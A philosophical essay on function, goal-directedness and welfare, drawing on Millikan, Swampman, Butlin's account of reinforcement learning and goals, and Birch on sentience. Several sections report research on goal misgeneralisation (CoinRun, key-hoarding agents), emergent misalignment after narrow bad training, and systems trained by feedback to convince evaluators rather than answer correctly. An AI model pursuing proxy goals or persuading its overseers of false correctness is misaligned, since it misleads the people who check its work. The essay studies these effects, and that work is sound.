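Wright's definition of function covers too much. Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. A gas hose leaks, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. By this definition, poisoning people is the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and other defenders of *selected-effect* theories therefore require a history of selection. They define a part's function as whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that caused organisms to keep having them. The leak has no predecessors,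 so it has no function on this view.

On such a theory, a part can misfire. Millikan's example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly every sperm fails. The galactose receptor of *E. coli* misfires when it leads the cell to a sugar the cell can't use. An observer who judged the cell only by where it swam would count this as a success, because the cell reached what its movements track, but by the standard that selection supplies, the movement is a mistake.

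This standard is reliable only if the history is accurate, and biologists usually have to reconstruct that history. Wright himself seems to have identified the wrong benefit in his plankton example.

### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact copy of a living man. The copy walks home and eats when he is hungry. Since nothing selected his organs and he has never learned anything, a selected-effect theory implies that his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood and that his hunger isn't for anything. Many philosophers take this as a refutation of the theory.

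Millikan accepts the implication. In her view, whether something is a heart depends on its history, so an object without the right ancestors isn't a heart, however exactly it resembles one. Butlin thinks agency also requires a history, and says that swampman would not *immediately* be an agent. Presumably swampman would become one as he learned from the results of his actions.

This is easier to accept for functions than for goals. If lightning assembled a copy of *E. coli*, all of Adler's experiments would give the same results with the copy as with the original. Anyone who defines a goal by how a system responds now would have to attribute the same goal to both cells. Swampman hardly matters as a problem about evidence, though, because elaborate food-finding circuits don't arise by chance, and a biologist who finds one in a cell can be confident that the cell has ancestors.

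### When training gives a system a goal

Machine learning offers a more realistic case of two systems that behave alike but have different histories. Butlin's paper (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, the correlation's role in the learning makes the pecking an action.

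AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets these conditions. It learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and it answers "panda" because some pattern in its activations correlates with pandas. But Butlin thinks it clearly doesn't pursue a goal. Its training was *supervised*, meaning that each picture came with the right answer and the network's answer didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action changes the situation the system faces next, and the reward may come many steps later.

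One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action. After every step, the system corrects its estimate by the error

error = R + γQ(next action) − Q(this action)

Here R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a robot must leave the kitchen for the corridor and then enter its dock. Docking gives a reward of 10, leaving the kitchen gives none, and γ is 0.9. Every estimate starts at zero, and the robot corrects each estimate by the full error. On the first trip, the error is 0 for leaving the kitchen and 10 for docking. On the second, the error for leaving the kitchen is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. From then on, the robot assigns a value to leaving the kitchen because it leads to docking.

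In Butlin's view, this sensitivity to later consequences separates goals from functions. A *feature* of a system, such as a set of connections, acquires a function when feedback preserves it because of its effects. A *whole system* acquires a goal only if its learning uses information about how its outputs change what happens next, and does so in a way that tends to increase reward over many steps. He draws several conclusions:

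- A network that has stopped learning still has goals, because the right process formed its behaviour.
- A second network, trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's every move, has none.
- A program that plans routes on a map supplied by its programmers has none either, because it hasn't learned.
- A language model trained only to predict the next word has none, because during training its outputs never affect its later inputs.

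The last conclusion no longer applies to most models in use. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks in which each command changes what the model sees next, and such a model would probably qualify.

The copied network is the difficult case because no disturbance experiment could distinguish it from the original. Dennett would say that there is no further difference to find. Butlin replies that the original's training was itself sensitive to consequences, whereas describing the copy's training in terms of consequences is only an interpretation of its data. Their histories do differ, but this doesn't affect how either network will behave. Butlin also says that his account isn't meant to capture the distinction psychologists draw between goal-directed action and habit. A rat's habitual lever press could therefore count as an action on his account because the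 rat learned it from reward, even if the rat no longer wants the food.

### Trained to fetch a coin

Even if reinforcement learning gives a system a goal, the record of what earned reward in training can be a misleading guide to what that goal is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed why. Its experiments, published at a conference in 2022, are now dated, and they used small networks that each learned a single kind of game from scratch.

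The best-known game is CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the player could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

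An agent may often get a coin without seeking it, so its success rate alone is weak evidence of its goal. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had been moved. A baseline agent, included to check how often an agent might get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The extra 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

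The agent that ran to the right could still have had either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Its *critic*, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. Training with a single reward had therefore produced two components that tracked different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

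In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its keys displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent had come to seek keys for their own sake, although in training they were only a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who care about food and love more than about having as many descendants as possible.

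A wider range of training situations helps an agent learn the intended goal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Someone using a training record as evidence should therefore check whether, and how often, it includes situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal if such situations are rare enough. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always ignores it there loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct this behaviour.

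### Later evidence, including language models

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and 96 learned to seek a first object and then a second. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs, with 100 trials per pair. Most of these pairs were new to the agent.

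The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two they would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first rewarded object, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the objects could change what it ended up seeking.

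Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So an observer can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will pick up. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence with good accuracy, but they fitted it to data from similar agents in the same mazes. These are toy agents, and nobody has such a model for a commercial AI system.

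Language models show the same gap between training and goal. In 2022, Google DeepMind gave its model Gopher sums such as x + y − 3. Gopher had to ask for the values of the unknowns before answering. All the examples in the prompt had two unknowns. When given a sum with none, Gopher still asked an unnecessary question, as if asking were part of the goal. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* stresses that this case involved no reinforcement learning. However, Gopher's only "training" for the task was the handful of examples in the prompt, so it may have been continuing a pattern of text rather than pursuing a goal.

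A stronger result concerns models whose weights changed. Nature Asia summarises a 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, in which training a model to behave badly at one task led it to behave badly at unrelated ones. The effect appeared in several models, including GPT-4o. Someone who read only the training record would have expected the bad behaviour to stay within the trained task. How the behaviour spreads remains unclear, so the finding is better evidence against inferring goals from the training record than for any particular goal.

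The training record can also mislead when the reward differs from what the designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The systems may have learned exactly what was rewarded. Even perfect feedback can fail to show which goal a system learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct. If every training label is right, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward, because they differ only on code that would fool the engineer, and the training data includes no such code.

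### Parts that keep the whole going

Some philosophers and biologists hold an *organisational* account, on which a part's function depends on what it does now to keep the system in existence, and think it a mistake to consider the past at all. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need it to do so to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. How fast the heart should pump also depends on the body's present state. On this account, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it starts beating, even though it has no evolutionary history.

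The two approaches also disagree about ordinary cases. A craving for sugar may have helped human ancestors survive but now make a person ill, so past selection gives it a function that its present effects don't. The organisational approach has trouble explaining the function of sperm, which do nothing to maintain the body that makes them. Defenders can answer that the relevant system is the lineage, not the individual, but this brings their account closer to the selection approach, which relies on history.

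Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself much as a river deepens its own bed, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They don't think one habit is enough for a subject with standards of its own, and compare it to a parasite. Standards arise when many habits depend on one another, so that an action can support or undermine the whole web. For behaviour to be truly purposeful, they also require that the system:

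- *starts* an action in relation to a goal;
- *adjusts* the action when something gets in the way;
- *ends* it in a way that fits the result, by registering success, persisting, or giving up coherently.

These three requirements are useful to an experimenter because each has visible signs. A system can meet them even when it fails to reach its goal. Barandiaran and Rama apply them to a well-known mistake by infants, who find a toy several times in one place, watch someone hide it in another, and still reach for the first. The infants qualify as purposeful, and the mistake comes from a conflict between their goals and their established ways of reaching.

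### Direction from outside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that a thing is directed by a larger structure surrounding it, which they call a *field*. For example, a dung beetle with a fresh ball of dung heads straight away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. It uses polarised light from the sky to hold its course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle needs its brain to do this, but Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside the brain contains the information about which way to go.

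Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a small degree, since gravity directs it to the bottom. Most people in the debate would treat that as a reason to reject the theory, just as they wanted to exclude the marble in its bowl. Babcock and McShea distinguish the rock from an *agent*, in which the directing field lies inside the system. A swimmer has no agency in being carried out to sea by a current, but she does have agency when she swims out to escape noisy children, because a want directs her muscles. They suggest that a want may be a large pattern of neural activity surrounding the smaller centres that control movement.

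The beetle experiment shows that beetles need the light to keep their direction, which is a narrower claim than Babcock and McShea's. It doesn't show that the light makes leaving the pile their goal, since the same sky is overhead when a beetle is feeding. Babcock and McShea themselves say that knowing the field isn't enough to predict whether something will respond to it, and that one has to study the responder's internal mechanisms.

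### A hunger circuit and a battery monitor

The AgRP neurons of a mouse fit the organisational account well. They help the mouse to eat, eating maintains the body, and the body maintains the neurons. The account also lets us count prolonged low activity in a starving mouse as an error, because it would endanger the body and therefore the neurons.

A robot's battery monitor is part of a similar but much weaker loop. The monitor sends the robot to its dock, and the current there keeps the monitor running. But the robot neither builds nor repairs the monitor, and if the battery runs flat, someone can charge it a month later and the robot will work as before, whereas a mouse that has starved to death can't be revived with food. Barandiaran and Rama group cars with rocks and tables. By their standard, the monitor's function comes almost entirely from the people who made the robot and use it.

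Babcock and McShea would look for what guides each system. Neither the hunger circuit nor the monitor contains information about where energy is. A smell may guide the mouse and a beacon on the dock may guide the robot, much as the sky guides the beetle. The circuit and the monitor help determine whether those signals affect movement, so both could count as part of an internal hierarchy. It is less clear that either is a *field*. AgRP neurons are a small group of cells that act on much larger parts of the brain, and the monitor is a chip, so control seems to run from small to large.

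An experimenter could test one account by blocking the beacon and the other by disconnecting the monitor, but the robot would probably miss its dock in both cases. Those results would show that the robot needs both the beacon and the monitor, but would not settle which account is correct.

### Goals, interests and feeling

The argument matters in practice because many people think that a being with goals of its own can be better or worse off. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, makes the link between having goals and being better or worse off a matter of definition. He argues that adding complexity never gives a marble in a bowl or a swinging pendulum a goal. A pendulum hung from a balloon, with a magnet under it and a link to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, still isn't trying to come to rest, in his view because coming to rest does nobody any good. If the marble and bowl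 were an animal's organ of balance, they would contribute to a goal, although the marble would roll exactly as before.

For Bedau, something is good for a system only if the system has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. A steady inflow keeps a whirlpool going in a bath but isn't good for the whirlpool. A governor that regulates a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine. Recharging a household robot likewise seems to benefit its users rather than the robot.

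Having a goal is weak evidence that a system has interests. On Bedau's account, one must already know that a system's behaviour benefits someone before calling the system goal-directed, and a benefit to its owner is enough. Bedau also says that explaining why plants have interests and stones don't would take a theory of value, which he doesn't offer, so his account can't settle whether a robot has interests.

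*Desire-based* theories of welfare hold that a being's life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. *AI Wellbeing* argues that some existing AI agents already have desires and so may have welfare. This conclusion requires that the desires belong to the system itself, not to its owner, its developer or a character it is playing. They must also be desires in a fuller sense than a thermostat's goal of 20 °C, or thermostats would have welfare too. Many philosophers add that only a conscious being can have welfare.

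Behaviour is an especially unreliable guide to consciousness in language models. Researchers who study animals look for markers of sentience, the capacity to feel, such as tending a wound or giving up a reward to avoid injury. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch warns of a "gaming problem", which arises because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain and desire and can reproduce the markers whether or not it feels anything. Given this training, we would expect an agent to write about its fear of running out of energy even if it felt none.

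Walter's tortoise and the simulated animal that collected coloured balls learned nothing from human writing, so this problem doesn't arise for them. But even if they had a goal of securing energy, that wouldn't show that running low feels bad to them. A person's kidneys regulate the water in the blood without the person feeling it. Even in mice, which probably do feel hunger, the strength of the drive doesn't settle how it feels. The mice that Chen and colleagues stimulated to eat heavily made no effort to stop the stimulation. We also can't conclude that a system feels nothing because it lacks an energy-seeking goal. A hospital patient on a drip may have no appetite and not try to get food, yet still be in pain.
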